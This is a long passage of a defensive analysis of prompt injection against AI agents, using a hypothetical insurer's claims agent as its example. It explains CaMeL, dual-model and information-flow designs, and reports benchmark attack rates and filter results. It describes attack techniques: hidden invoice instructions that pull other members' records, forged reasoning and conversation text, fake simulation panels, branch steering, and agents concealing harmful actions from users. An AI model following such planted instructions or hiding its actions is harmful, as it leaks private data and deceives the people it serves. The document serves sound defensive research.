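If an agent needs all three properties in one session, a person or some other reliable check has to approve what it does. Developers can sometimes change which properties an agent has during the session. For example, an agent might browse the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

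The claims agent has all three properties. It needs both letters and records to decide a claim, so the insurer can restrict only its communication. For an email assistant with the same problem, Meta suggests sending messages only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. The first option wouldn't stop the former husband from obtaining his former wife's record if the agent can still read it, because he is a trusted recipient. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, and the insurer would need both.

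The rule that David C quotes handles this case better. It reduces a model's privileges to those of the party whose text the model is processing. With the man's letter in its context, the agent could look up only what the man could, so it couldn't look up record 9082. But it would also lose powers that its job requires and claimants don't have, such as approving a payment. The Record reports that the rule's author acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

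Neither rule covers how to move facts safely from a letter into a session that has authority. The insurer needs the treatment, the date and the price, but must keep the hidden instruction out of that session.

### Two models instead of one

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but it never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. When the quarantined model summarises an email, ordinary software stores the summary under a name such as `$email-summary-1`. The privileged model can then instruct the software to display `$email-summary-1` without the summary entering its own context.

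This design still lets an attacker change the data a plan uses. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, using the address in the notes from their last meeting. The privileged model calls the quarantined model to find the address. If an attacker has tampered with the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the assistant will follow the correct plan but send the document there.

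Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich pointed out this gap in 2025 and designed CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", to close it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the steps:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted version of the programming language Python. The program contains the tool calls for the whole task.
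2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. The privileged model doesn't see the results.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model, which returns a value in a set format, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter attaches tags, called capabilities, to each value. They record where the value came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their tags.
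5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags on the values going into it, and then allows the call, refuses it or asks the user.

An injection can still manipulate the quarantined model, but *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the injection can then only alter the value of a variable and cannot send instructions back to the privileged model.

### The hostile letter under CaMeL

Suppose an employee asks the claims agent to process case 7731. The privileged model has only this request and a description of the tools, and might write the following plan, simplified here:

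```
member   = case_member(7731)
invoice  = read_attachment(7731)
record   = read_record(member)
facts    = quarantined_model("Find the treatment, date and price", invoice)
decision = apply_cover_rules(record, facts)
send_email(to   = address_on_file(member),
           text = fill_template(decision, facts))
```

The hidden text in the man's invoice is an instruction to retrieve the treatment history of member 9082. The privileged model never reads it. The quarantined model does, and may try to follow it, but it can't open records and can return only a treatment, a date and a price. At worst, this instruction can make it put odd text in the treatment field. It can't put the woman's diagnoses there, because no line of the plan fetches them.

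A badly written plan might instead take the membership number from the letter, where the man could have written 9082. As with Bob's address, separating the two models doesn't solve this problem, but the tags do if the insurer has written a policy that `read_record` accepts only numbers from the case system. The interpreter has tagged 9082 as coming from a letter, so it blocks the lookup.

The two-rule policy described earlier, which compares each request with a signed credential, would also refuse this request. That policy is simpler, and it works because every case concerns one known member. Tags are more useful when people can say which sources to trust but can't list the permitted values in advance.

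CaMeL also reduces how much private data reaches an outside model provider. The privileged model writes programs, so it has to be capable, but it sees none of the tool results. Willison notes that the quarantined model can be smaller and might run on the user's own machine. An insurer could therefore rent a powerful model for planning and keep members' diagnoses on its own computers.

### Labels that follow the data

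CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, which labels data by source and sensitivity and uses those labels to restrict where the data may go. *SPA* (2026) describes the two kinds of label that matter for agents. Confidentiality labels keep sensitive data from unauthorised recipients. Integrity labels keep untrustworthy data from influencing actions that need trustworthy inputs.

In the simplest version, a value computed from two others takes the labels of both:

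```
label(result) = label(a) ∪ label(b)
```

The price on the invoice has the label {untrusted}, and the member's record has the label {confidential}. The decision depends on both, so its label is {untrusted, confidential}. A policy against emailing anything with both labels would block every decision letter the insurer sends. The confidentiality label therefore has to name the permitted readers, so that member 4417's data can go only to member 4417.

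FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), separates the models less strictly. Its planning model can either keep a tool result in a variable without reading it or read it. The model's context has a label that combines the labels of everything the model has read, and software checks each tool call against that label. After reading the man's invoice, the planning model could no longer make calls that require a trusted context. In effect, software enforces the privilege-drop rule. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) presents a similar arrangement, in which a model keeps its tools after reading untrusted data but labels restrict how it can use them.

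### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

In CaMeL's own 2025 tests on AgentDojo's simulated office tasks, the benchmark counted only two injections as successful. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) examines both. In one, the user had told the agent to make a payment as a document directed, and the attacker had changed the document. CaMeL's developers had excluded such cases from the threats it was meant to stop. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark's scoring software mistook the attacker's quoted text for a successful attack.

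According to Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) in *AgentDyn*, almost no attacks succeeded against CaMeL in its original AgentDojo results, and its utility stayed high. In later reruns by other teams, it failed many more tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run on the whole benchmark in which none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The SecureClaw system completed 59 but let a few attacks through. When Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with its policies on, it stopped every attack and completed 18 of 48 attempts. With the policies off, it completed about twice as many, but some attacks succeeded.

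Both teams were promoting rival designs, and the SecureClaw team had to adapt CaMeL's code, so the exact numbers deserve some caution. The banking test still suggests that the losses came from the policies, because turning them on halved the number of completed tasks, while the models were separated throughout. Separation also provided much of the protection. In 97 of the 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack, the attack needed an action that would never appear in the plan for that task. For example, an attacker cannot move money if the user has only asked for a summary of recent transactions.

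Some of the tasks that agents can no longer complete under security policies were unsafe to begin with. The system in *Language-Based Agent Control* completed 15 of 21 workplace-chat tasks without policies and 8 with them, and Garby and colleagues quote its developers as saying that many tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit". One example is having an agent follow any payment instructions it finds in a document. Asking the user to confirm can allow the agent to complete such tasks, but users may approve without looking.

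Other losses come from crude policies. In *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) examine CaMeL's rule for payments on AgentDojo, which allows a transfer only if the recipient comes directly from the user and is entitled to see all its details. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill that arrived by email, the rule blocks the payment because the recipient's details come from the bill. If a user asks it to pay Joe back for some flowers, the agent may look up the price online, where an attacker could plant a higher one. The rule allows that payment because it doesn't check where the amount came from.

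### Simpler designs for narrower jobs

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They describe six designs that limit what an agent can do in exchange for stronger protection.

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if the text is in the results |
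| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads outside data | The contents of those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and gives a restricted answer | The answer about that document |
| Dual LLM | A quarantined model reads, and a privileged model acts | The values that the quarantined model extracts |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program first, as in CaMeL | The values that the program handles |
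| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's message once the model has acted on it | The action the model takes before the removal |

Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices in a folder and email them to the accounts department. In an ordinary agent, instructions hidden in one hostile file could make the model email other files to a stranger. Under map-reduce, a separate model call reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. Another call then sends the matching files, and the yes-or-no answers can't carry instructions to it. An attacker can still get a hostile file marked as an invoice, but could have done the same by sending a fake invoice. The paper recommends either this pattern or the dual-model one for assistants that screen CVs.

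Context minimisation protects against malicious instructions in the user's own message. For example, a customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add text meant to win a large discount. The model first turns the request into a database query for current offers. The software then deletes the customer's message, so the model writes its reply without the added text in its context.

The insurer's agent handles nearly every claim in the same way, so a developer could simplify the design further by writing the six-step plan once, testing it and using it for every case. The insurer would then need a model only to extract facts from letters, and wouldn't have to trust one to write good plans.

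### Plans that have to change

Fixed plans fail when an agent has to read something before it knows what to do next. The insurer's plan would break on a letter that turned out to be a complaint, though the software could pass that letter to a member of staff. General assistants meet such surprises constantly. Xiang and colleagues describe an agent that tries to fetch last week's sales from a billing service and finds that the service has moved to a new address. An agent with a fixed plan would repeat the failed call instead of reading the updated documentation and trying again.

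This weakness barely shows on AgentDojo, because only 6 of its 97 tasks require a change of plan. Li and colleagues therefore built a harder benchmark, AgentDyn, with 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. Every task requires the agent to change its plan and to follow a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's. CaMeL's task completion dropped severely on AgentDyn because it relies heavily on its first plan. Progent, which updates its permissions during a task, also did much worse than on AgentDojo, because accurate permissions are harder to write for a larger set of tools.

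A planner could try to cover every eventuality with branches, such as looking up the new address if the call fails. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tried this with agents that operate a computer through its screen. About half the steps in their plans were fallbacks that didn't run on any given attempt. The branches also allowed a new attack, which the paper calls branch steering. A fake button on a web page could lead the agent to take a branch that its plan permitted but that was dangerous in the circumstances.

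AGENTSYS, by Wen and colleagues, lets the agent change its plan. The main model starts a worker, a separate model call with its own context, to use a tool and read the result. The worker returns only the fields that the main model specified, and ordinary software checks their format. The main model then chooses its next step. Keeping raw text out of the main context matters most early in a task. In undefended agents on four-step tasks, injections in the first tool result worked 60.5% of the time, compared with 15.4% for those in the second.

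With AGENTSYS, 0.78% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded, and the agent completed 64.4% of ordinary tasks, about the same as an undefended one. With isolation but not the extra checks that Wen and colleagues added, 2.19% of attacks succeeded. The result is encouraging, but the guarantee is weaker than CaMeL's because the main model bases its plan on values that came from untrusted text, and a free-text field could contain an instruction. AgentDyn's criticism of fixed plans favours AGENTSYS, and the two papers share some authors.

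Xiang and colleagues accept that some changes of plan need a model's judgement, since no simple rule can determine whether a new web address suits the task. They would show the judging model only a structured description of the proposed change, never the web page or email that prompted it. They concede that this approach rules out a complete formal guarantee, and aim instead to make attacks harder. Developers would still have to train the model to resist manipulation, but for a much narrower job than reading arbitrary text. The user would still have to decide some questions, such as which emails count as urgent.

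### Gaps at the edges

The separation can also fail when one agent passes work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), who include one of CaMeL's developers, built a system of three agents and protected each with CaMeL, without any policies. In a database of job applicants, they planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. They then asked the system to send a summary of the applicants to Julie on Slack. The first agent retrieved the data, and the second summarised it safely. But the second agent then put the summary inside its request to the third, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The third agent's privileged model read the planted instruction and added an email to its plan.

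The remedy is to send instructions and data between agents through separate channels, so that the receiving agent's privileged model reads only the instructions. In a wider test with five models, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with the separate channels. Agents completed fewer tasks with the separate channels, though the drop was smaller with the strongest models.

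Label tracking can also miss leaks. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL labels a variable as confidential only when a line of code that depends on confidential data changes it. Suppose a program sets a variable to "ill" and changes it to "well" if a member's record contains no diagnosis. For a member who is ill, nothing changes, so the variable keeps its public label while revealing that there is a diagnosis. An attacker would need to get such a program into the plan, which is difficult when the model that writes the plan never reads the attacker's text. Garby and colleagues built an alternative with machine-checked proofs that labels spread correctly. Attacks on it succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs. In both, the plan had explicitly marked a document as trusted and the attacker had changed the payment request inside it.

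Language models paraphrase, which makes labels harder to track. Cai and Wen (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, argue that tracking also has to cover reworded text, influence on decisions and notes saved for later sessions. Their tool tracks these by auditing an agent's activity afterwards, so it can reveal a leak but not block it. FLOWSEAL, from *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), checks a message before the agent sends it. Software lists every record the agent has accessed, and a model compares the outgoing text with those records. Unlike the DLP check on names and numbers, this could catch the former wife's treatment history in a letter that doesn't identify her. But because the comparison relies on a model, an attacker may be able to fool it.

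### False facts and unwritten policies

Labels don't show whether a fact is true. If the man's invoice claims 900 dollars for a treatment that cost 90, the quarantined model will extract the false price correctly, the policy will allow the email, and the insurer will overpay. Garby and colleagues note that several independent systems failed on the same few cases, including payments directed by a document, and regard these failures as a limit of information-flow control in general.

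In the case of the father and the child's clinic, the outcome depends on how the insurer builds its letters. If the template has no place for a clinic's name, an instruction hidden in the invoice can't simply make the agent insert it. If a quarantined model wrote the letter freely from the record and the invoice, the same instruction might succeed, and a policy that listed the father as a permitted reader of the child's record would allow the email. Templates are safer, but they produce worse answers to unusual questions.

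Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. CaMeL's developers acknowledge this burden and say that prompt injection is "not fully solved". Willison, who called CaMeL the first credible defence he had seen that didn't just add more AI, was nervous about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

SC Media reported in August 2026 that no mainstream agent software had adopted CaMeL or the dual-model pattern, naming Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI. Most of these are coding tools, and coding agents constantly have to read error messages before deciding what to do next. An insurer that wants this separation will probably have to build or commission it, which is more manageable for an agent with one routine job than for a general assistant.

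## How well models now resist, and what filters around them add

An insurer that buys an ordinary agent, instead of commissioning one built like CaMeL, relies on the model not to follow instructions planted in a letter. Attack success rates published in 2026 range from zero to more than 50%. They vary with the model, how the testers chose their attacks, how many tries they allowed and whether they left filters on.

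### A public competition

Gray Swan AI, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran a three-week competition with AI developers and government institutes in the United Kingdom and the United States. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models.

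In each of the 41 scenarios, an agent had an ordinary task, and competitors inserted text into something it would read along the way, such as an email or a code comment. In one scenario, a user asked about urgent emails, and the competitor controlled a marketing email in the same inbox. To win, the competitor had to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Other scenarios involved healthcare, finance, programming and operating a computer through its screen.

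In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its reply hid this from the user. Software checked the action, and a language model judged the reply. About 3% of attempts succeeded.

Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate was 4.8% for Moonshot's Kimi K2, and 1.0% and 1.3% for Anthropic's two smaller models. The results look worse when counted by scenario, since competitors succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios and against Gemini in all 37.

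The concealment condition also makes these rates lower than the rate at which agents did harm. Gemini carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those. The same calculation for Opus 4.5 turns 0.5% into about 2%. For regulated data the higher figure matters more, because a diagnosis that has gone to a stranger stays disclosed even if the agent mentions it afterwards. (The mention would at least tell the insurer that it had a breach.)

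More capable models weren't reliably more resistant to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 score about the same on a test of difficult science questions, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. Across all the models, the correlation between that score and the attack success rate was weak and not statistically significant. Dziemian and colleagues think the developer's training methods matter more than general ability. If they are right, an insurer can't rely on improvements in general ability alone to make models resistant.

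Competitors also showed no sign of running out of ideas, as successes accumulated at a fairly steady rate over the course of the attempts. Forging the model's own reasoning worked best, succeeding in 4.3% of attempts, but many other techniques came close. One of them was forging part of a conversation. In a healthcare example, the planted text contained invented messages in which the patient asked to cancel a medical consultation.

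### Attacks that carry over between models

Dziemian and colleagues tested whether attacks that work on one model also work on others by running 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. The attacks worked 53% of the time on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5% on Opus 4.5. These rates are much higher than those in the competition because every attack had already worked on at least one model.

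Prompt injection attacks on Opus 4.5 succeed 0.5% or 2.5% of the time, depending on which attacks are counted. On an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. A vendor could truthfully quote any of these figures.

Attacks transferred far better from strong models to weak ones than the reverse. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, while those that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked 0% of the time on Opus 4.5. So attackers who beat the strongest model can reuse their attacks widely, but testers who borrow attacks from weak models learn little about a strong one.

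Some attacks worked across scenarios and models with hardly any adjustment. One competitor wrote 63 nearly identical texts, with a fake control panel, claiming that the agent was inside a simulation. Together, they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that training needs support from defences in the surrounding system. Their co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, who would have reason to prefer a different conclusion.

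### Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra

Most of the models in the competition date from 2025, and developers have since improved on them a good deal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, its pre-release testing report, uses a newer Gray Swan benchmark with 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks that worked well across several models. The results estimate how likely an attacker is to succeed within a given number of attempts.

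Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Among other developers' models, Meta's Muse Spark had the lowest rate, at 16.5%. The rate was 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% for the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic tested its own models without extra filters but tested competitors' models through their public services, which may include filters, so the real gap between the models could be even wider.

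OpenAI has since released a more resistant model, GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on a larger set of 1,810 Gray Swan attacks, with a success rate within 15 attempts of 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's rate on the smaller set was 20.0%, so the sets differ in difficulty, and Astra's 8.5% is not directly comparable with Opus 5's 2.0%. OpenAI also tested Astra with safeguards enabled.

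A developer's own tests can rank models differently from outside ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's test of indirect injection, attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on Sol and 2.94% on Luna. On Gray Swan's benchmark, however, attackers succeeded against Luna more than twice as often as against Sol.

Results also depend on what the agent is doing. The next table gives Anthropic's figures for four of its models without filters. All four used extended thinking, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it acts.

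| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | 5.5% | 2.0% | 5.9% | 2.6% |
| Coding, per attempt | 7.03% | 0.56% | 0.31% | 0.45% |
| Operating a computer, per attempt | 7.14% | 0.54% | 2.25% | 0.82% |
| Using a web browser, per attempt | 31.5% | 3.70% | 0.93% | 29.7% |

Mythos 5 is close to the best of the four in the first three tests, but nearly a third of browser attacks worked on it. Sonnet 5 did best against browser attacks and worst on Gray Swan's benchmark. None of these tests involves a claims agent reading scanned invoices, so the insurer can't assume its own agent's results would match any of them.

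The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is still impressive. The attack success rate fell by about 90% in all three tests that count single attempts. This is the best evidence for the view that models will soon be good enough. Whether they will be good enough for the claims agent depends partly on what "good enough" means and partly on filters that the table leaves out.

### Probes and auto mode

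Anthropic adds two kinds of learned filter to its products. Probes check each tool result before the model acts on it and flag content that looks like an injected instruction. Some products offer an auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks tool calls it rates as dangerous.

If a product with auto mode handled the former husband's claim, the filters would have two chances to stop him:

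1. The scaffolding opens the invoice, and a probe checks the text. It might flag the hidden sentence about billing rules.
2. If the probe misses the sentence and the model obeys it, the model requests record 9082. The classifier judges this request before the software runs it, and might block it.

Anthropic says that its browser product uses classifiers to look for hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive buttons, and that a detection adjusts Claude's behaviour. A detection doesn't necessarily stop the agent, so some of the protection still depends on how the model responds to the warning.

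Probes alone helped unevenly. In the coding test, they cut the attack success rate against Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18% of attempts, and the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack from 13 to 4 out of 40. They made no measurable difference when Opus 5 operated a computer without extended thinking. Against Mythos 5 in the coding test, attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios with probes and 8 without. That difference may well be chance, but the result doesn't suggest strong protection.

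Auto mode did much better in the browser test, which had 129 scenarios with ten attempts at each, using attacks by professional testers. Without filters, 3.70% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, across 11 scenarios, and with auto mode on, none did.

The headline and opening of The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* attribute the zero successful attacks to the model, but the article later explains that this result applies only with auto mode on. Results for the other models show how much the filters contributed. Roughly 380 of the 1,290 attempts on Mythos 5 worked without filters, and none worked with auto mode. Attackers could redirect Opus 4.8 in most of the scenarios without filters, but auto mode reduced their successes from about 406 to one, making it almost as safe in this test as the most resistant model.

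By the usual statistical rule, zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% of scenarios. That limit only holds for work and attackers similar to those in the test. Anthropic describes attackers who refine their texts by interacting with the model, but doesn't say whether they could also practise against auto mode. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, the filter PIGuard also looked perfect until attackers could practise against it.

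The two layers check different things, and Anthropic says an attack has to defeat both independently. If each missed one attack in ten and their misses were unrelated, only one in a hundred would get past both. But a well-disguised attack may be hard for both to catch. The probe has little to flag in an instruction that reads like ordinary office procedure, and the classifier has little to block if the result is an ordinary-looking decision letter. The zero in the browser test can't show how often both layers would miss such attacks.

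An insurer would also need to know how often auto mode interferes with legitimate work, as PIGuard did, but Anthropic's injection results don't include that. An insurer that builds its own agent on a rented model may not get these filters, because Anthropic describes them as safeguards in its products.

### How much the tests prove

These tests favour the attacker in some ways. Competitors in the Gray Swan event could read the conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger, whereas the former husband knows neither. In the coding and computer tests, the attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario, but someone who sent an insurer 200 strange invoices would probably be noticed. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper limit for attacks with a single planted text. They also found that agents resisted best in the coding scenarios. They suspect this was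 because those scenarios were built from records of real coding work instead of simulated tools, which suggests that artificial scenarios may make models look weaker than they are.

Other features of the tests also favour the models. The 1,130 attacks in Anthropic's benchmark come from a competition against a range of models, and the attacker in its coding test had trained on earlier models. Attacks taken from weaker models had rarely worked on Opus 4.5, so attacks developed directly against Opus 5 could well succeed more often than these did. Anthropic used to publish results from a bounty programme in which outsiders attack its newest model, but it was still setting one up for Opus 5 when it released the card.

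A limit of 15 attempts understates what a persistent attacker can achieve. The Decoder reports that on the earlier benchmark, the success rate against Opus 4.5 rose from 4.7% with one attempt to 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Attackers can also rehearse elsewhere, as GPT-Red did before it attacked the vending machine. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, those on Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. A rehearsed letter would still have to work with the insurer's real instructions and tools, which an outsider can only guess.

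Anthropic ran the browser test itself, and AI companies sponsored Gray Swan's competition and received the data on attacks against their own models. That data should help them fix weaknesses, but newer models may then have been trained on attacks resembling those in the next benchmark. Anthropic did publish the 29.7% for Mythos 5 when it could have left it out, but not every developer is as open. VentureBeat compared what developers had released by spring 2026 and found no published injection benchmark for Google's Gemini 3 models.

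A model that resists planted text can still leak data. OpenAI gave its models workplace tasks that could be completed safely but had ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. Astra disclosed data it shouldn't have at a rate of 4.3%, compared with 14.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Giving the models a policy on when to ask the user for approval lowered Sol's rate to 8.8% but not Astra's, which was 4.5%. OpenAI made these tasks deliberately difficult, so ordinary work should produce fewer leaks. But an insurer whose members share names and addresses would still have some difficult tasks, and a probe that looks for hostile text wouldn't help with them because they contain none.

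### What repeated attempts add up to

If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

```
1 - (1 - p)^n
```

For Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, *p* is 0.2% and *n* is 15, which gives 3.0%. The measured figure is 2.0%. The same thing happens with other models:

| Model | One attempt | 15 attempts, if independent | 15 attempts, measured |
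|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 38% | 20.0% |

Rounding can't explain the gap. Even if the true rate for Opus 5 were 0.15%, the lowest rate that rounds to 0.2%, the formula would give 2.2%.

The likely explanation is that successful attacks cluster in a few weak scenarios. Suppose attacks never worked in 27 of the 28 scenarios and worked 5.6% of the time in the other one. The average over all 28 would be 0.2% for one attempt and 2.1% for fifteen, very close to the measured result. Other patterns could produce these numbers, but the computer test provides direct evidence of clustering. Opus 5 with extended thinking failed about 15 times in 2,800 attempts, and every failure was in the same one of 14 scenarios. If failures had been equally likely in every scenario, about nine scenarios would have had at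 least one.

The attacks worked about 7.5% of the time in that one weak scenario, although the published average is 0.54%. The insurer runs one agent doing one kind of job, so it needs to know whether that job is one of the weak scenarios.

### Five hundred letters

Suppose 500 hostile letters reach the insurer in a year and each has a 0.2% chance of redirecting the claims agent. On average, one letter a year would succeed. If the letters' outcomes are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. Most real letters would probably be cruder than the attacks in the benchmark, but one that a thief had carefully tested beforehand could have a much better chance than 0.2%.

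Clustering makes the average misleading too. If 28 insurers ran agents matching the 28 scenarios above and each received 500 hostile letters, one insurer would suffer about 28 successful attacks and the other 27 would have none. No insurer could tell from the published 0.2% average which one would be affected.

If attacks worked 5.6% of the time, the insurer could test its own agent with a hundred letters of similar quality and would almost certainly find the weakness. If none of the letters worked, the insurer could be more confident that its agent resists those attacks, but not attacks the testers hadn't thought of.

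The damage from a successful letter depends on what the agent can reach. The claims agent could read all 2 million records with its original database account, but only one with a credential for a single case, usually the record of the person who sent the letter. Replacing a model that fails 3.1% of the time with one that fails 0.2% of the time makes successful letters about fifteen times rarer, while restricting the account cuts the number of records the agent can read by a factor of 2 million.

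That factor overstates the practical difference, since a single email is unlikely to carry 2 million records. But even if a thief could get only fifty records out at a time, as in the first invoice with white text, limiting the agent to one record would reduce the loss per letter fiftyfold, even for a letter the thief had tested until it worked.

On these figures, model resistance isn't yet good enough to justify giving an agent access to every record, and a further tenfold improvement wouldn't change that. An insurer whose agent can reach 2 million records would face about a 10% chance each year of a breach that could affect all its members (500 letters at 0.02% each). The same rates look much more acceptable for an agent that can reach only one record. Model resistance also matters most for that agent, because when the harm lies inside the permitted record, as with the clinic's name in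 the father's letter, restricting the account's access any further would stop the agent from doing its job.

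## Whether infrastructure controls stop misuse of permitted access

The claims agent is allowed to read the claimant's record and email the claimant, because it can't settle a claim otherwise. It needs only those two permissions to name a child's new clinic in a letter to the father. Kiteworks' *Prompt Injection and the Limits of AI Safety Filters in Regulated Environments* argues that an injected instruction causes no compliance failure if a control on the data blocks the unauthorised request that follows. This holds for the former husband's invoice, which works only if the agent opens a record outside his case. But the control wouldn't stop the letter to the father, because both of the agent's requests are authorised.

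### What a rule can compare

A fixed rule compares values. The table applies such rules to harmful things the claims agent might do.

| Harmful action | Possible rule | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Opening another member's record | The record must belong to the member in the case | The engine refuses |
| Emailing a stranger | The address must be the one on file | The engine refuses |
| Exporting records in bulk | One record per case, with a limit on emails per hour | The engine refuses or cuts the export short |
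| Paying a forged invoice | The price must be within the usual range | The rule stops an inflated price but not a believable one |
| Rejecting a valid claim | Rejections above a set amount go to a person | Smaller rejections go out unchecked |
| Telling the father the clinic's name | The database masks that field | This works unless the claim depends on the clinic |

Rules work well against requests that involve the wrong record, an unknown recipient or a bulk export, because each contains a value that conflicts with something the insurer already knows. A request that carries out a wrong decision or sends an indiscreet sentence to the right person contains no such value. For example, the father's letter has the same address, sending account and record whether or not it names the clinic.

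The insurer could have the agent recommend claim decisions instead of making them. That would catch some forged invoices and wrong rejections, but only if employees review the recommendations properly.

### Gates on an agent that types commands

Researchers have tested how well rules control permitted actions most directly on agents that operate a computer by typing commands into its shell. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave such agents 40 tasks, including fixing bugs, organising files and setting up software. It also planted 56 attacks where the agents would come across them while working, such as in files, file names and the output of other programs. Each agent ran in an isolated container and issued one shell command per turn. Without defences, attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average across 19 models, according to a language model that judged the records of the runs.

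The researchers then tried two gates that check each command before it runs. Both take their rules from the user's request, so a hostile file can't change them:

- The Progent-style gate splits a command into the programs it would run and the places it would write or send data to. It allows the command only if a list drawn up for the task covers them.
- The CaMeL-style gate fixes a policy on where data may flow before the agent reads anything untrusted, then checks the destinations in each command.

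The table shows the attack success rate for each model, over about 200 combinations of an attack and a task.

| Model | No gate | CaMeL-style gate | Progent-style gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3% | 31.5% | 35.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 32.7% | 31.9% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% | 43.0% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.5% | 55.2% | 63.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 9.2% | 27.1% |

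The margins of error overlapped in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was Sonnet 4.6 with the Progent-style gate, where the attack rate rose. That result may be an artefact, since Nguyen and colleagues warn that Sonnet's low attack rate in their main test came from runs that hit a spending limit before finishing. With the Progent-style gate, three of the four models tested on ordinary tasks also completed 64% to 75% fewer of them.

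Meta-SecAlign, the Llama model trained to ignore injected instructions, reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 11.5% on the small version and from 29.6% to 7.8% on the large one, compared with the same models without the training. Of the three defences, only this one, which is inside the model, measurably improved security. An explicit warning in the prompt, repeated after every command, is also a model-level defence. In a separate comparison on especially vulnerable tasks, it reduced the attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%.

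The gates probably failed because many of the attacks used access the task required. One planted instruction was to change an account from "viewer" to "admin" in a settings file. Another was to switch a program to an older library version with a known security flaw. Both are small edits to project files, and an agent whose job is to edit those files needs permission to make them.

Much of this seemingly strong evidence against infrastructure controls doesn't carry over to the insurer. Nguyen and colleagues limit their conclusion to their own shell-level adaptations of CaMeL and Progent. Their CaMeL-style gate leaves out the quarantined model and the interpreter, so the model that plans the work still reads the hostile text. The original design keeps that text away from the planning model, which stops many attacks before any policy applies.

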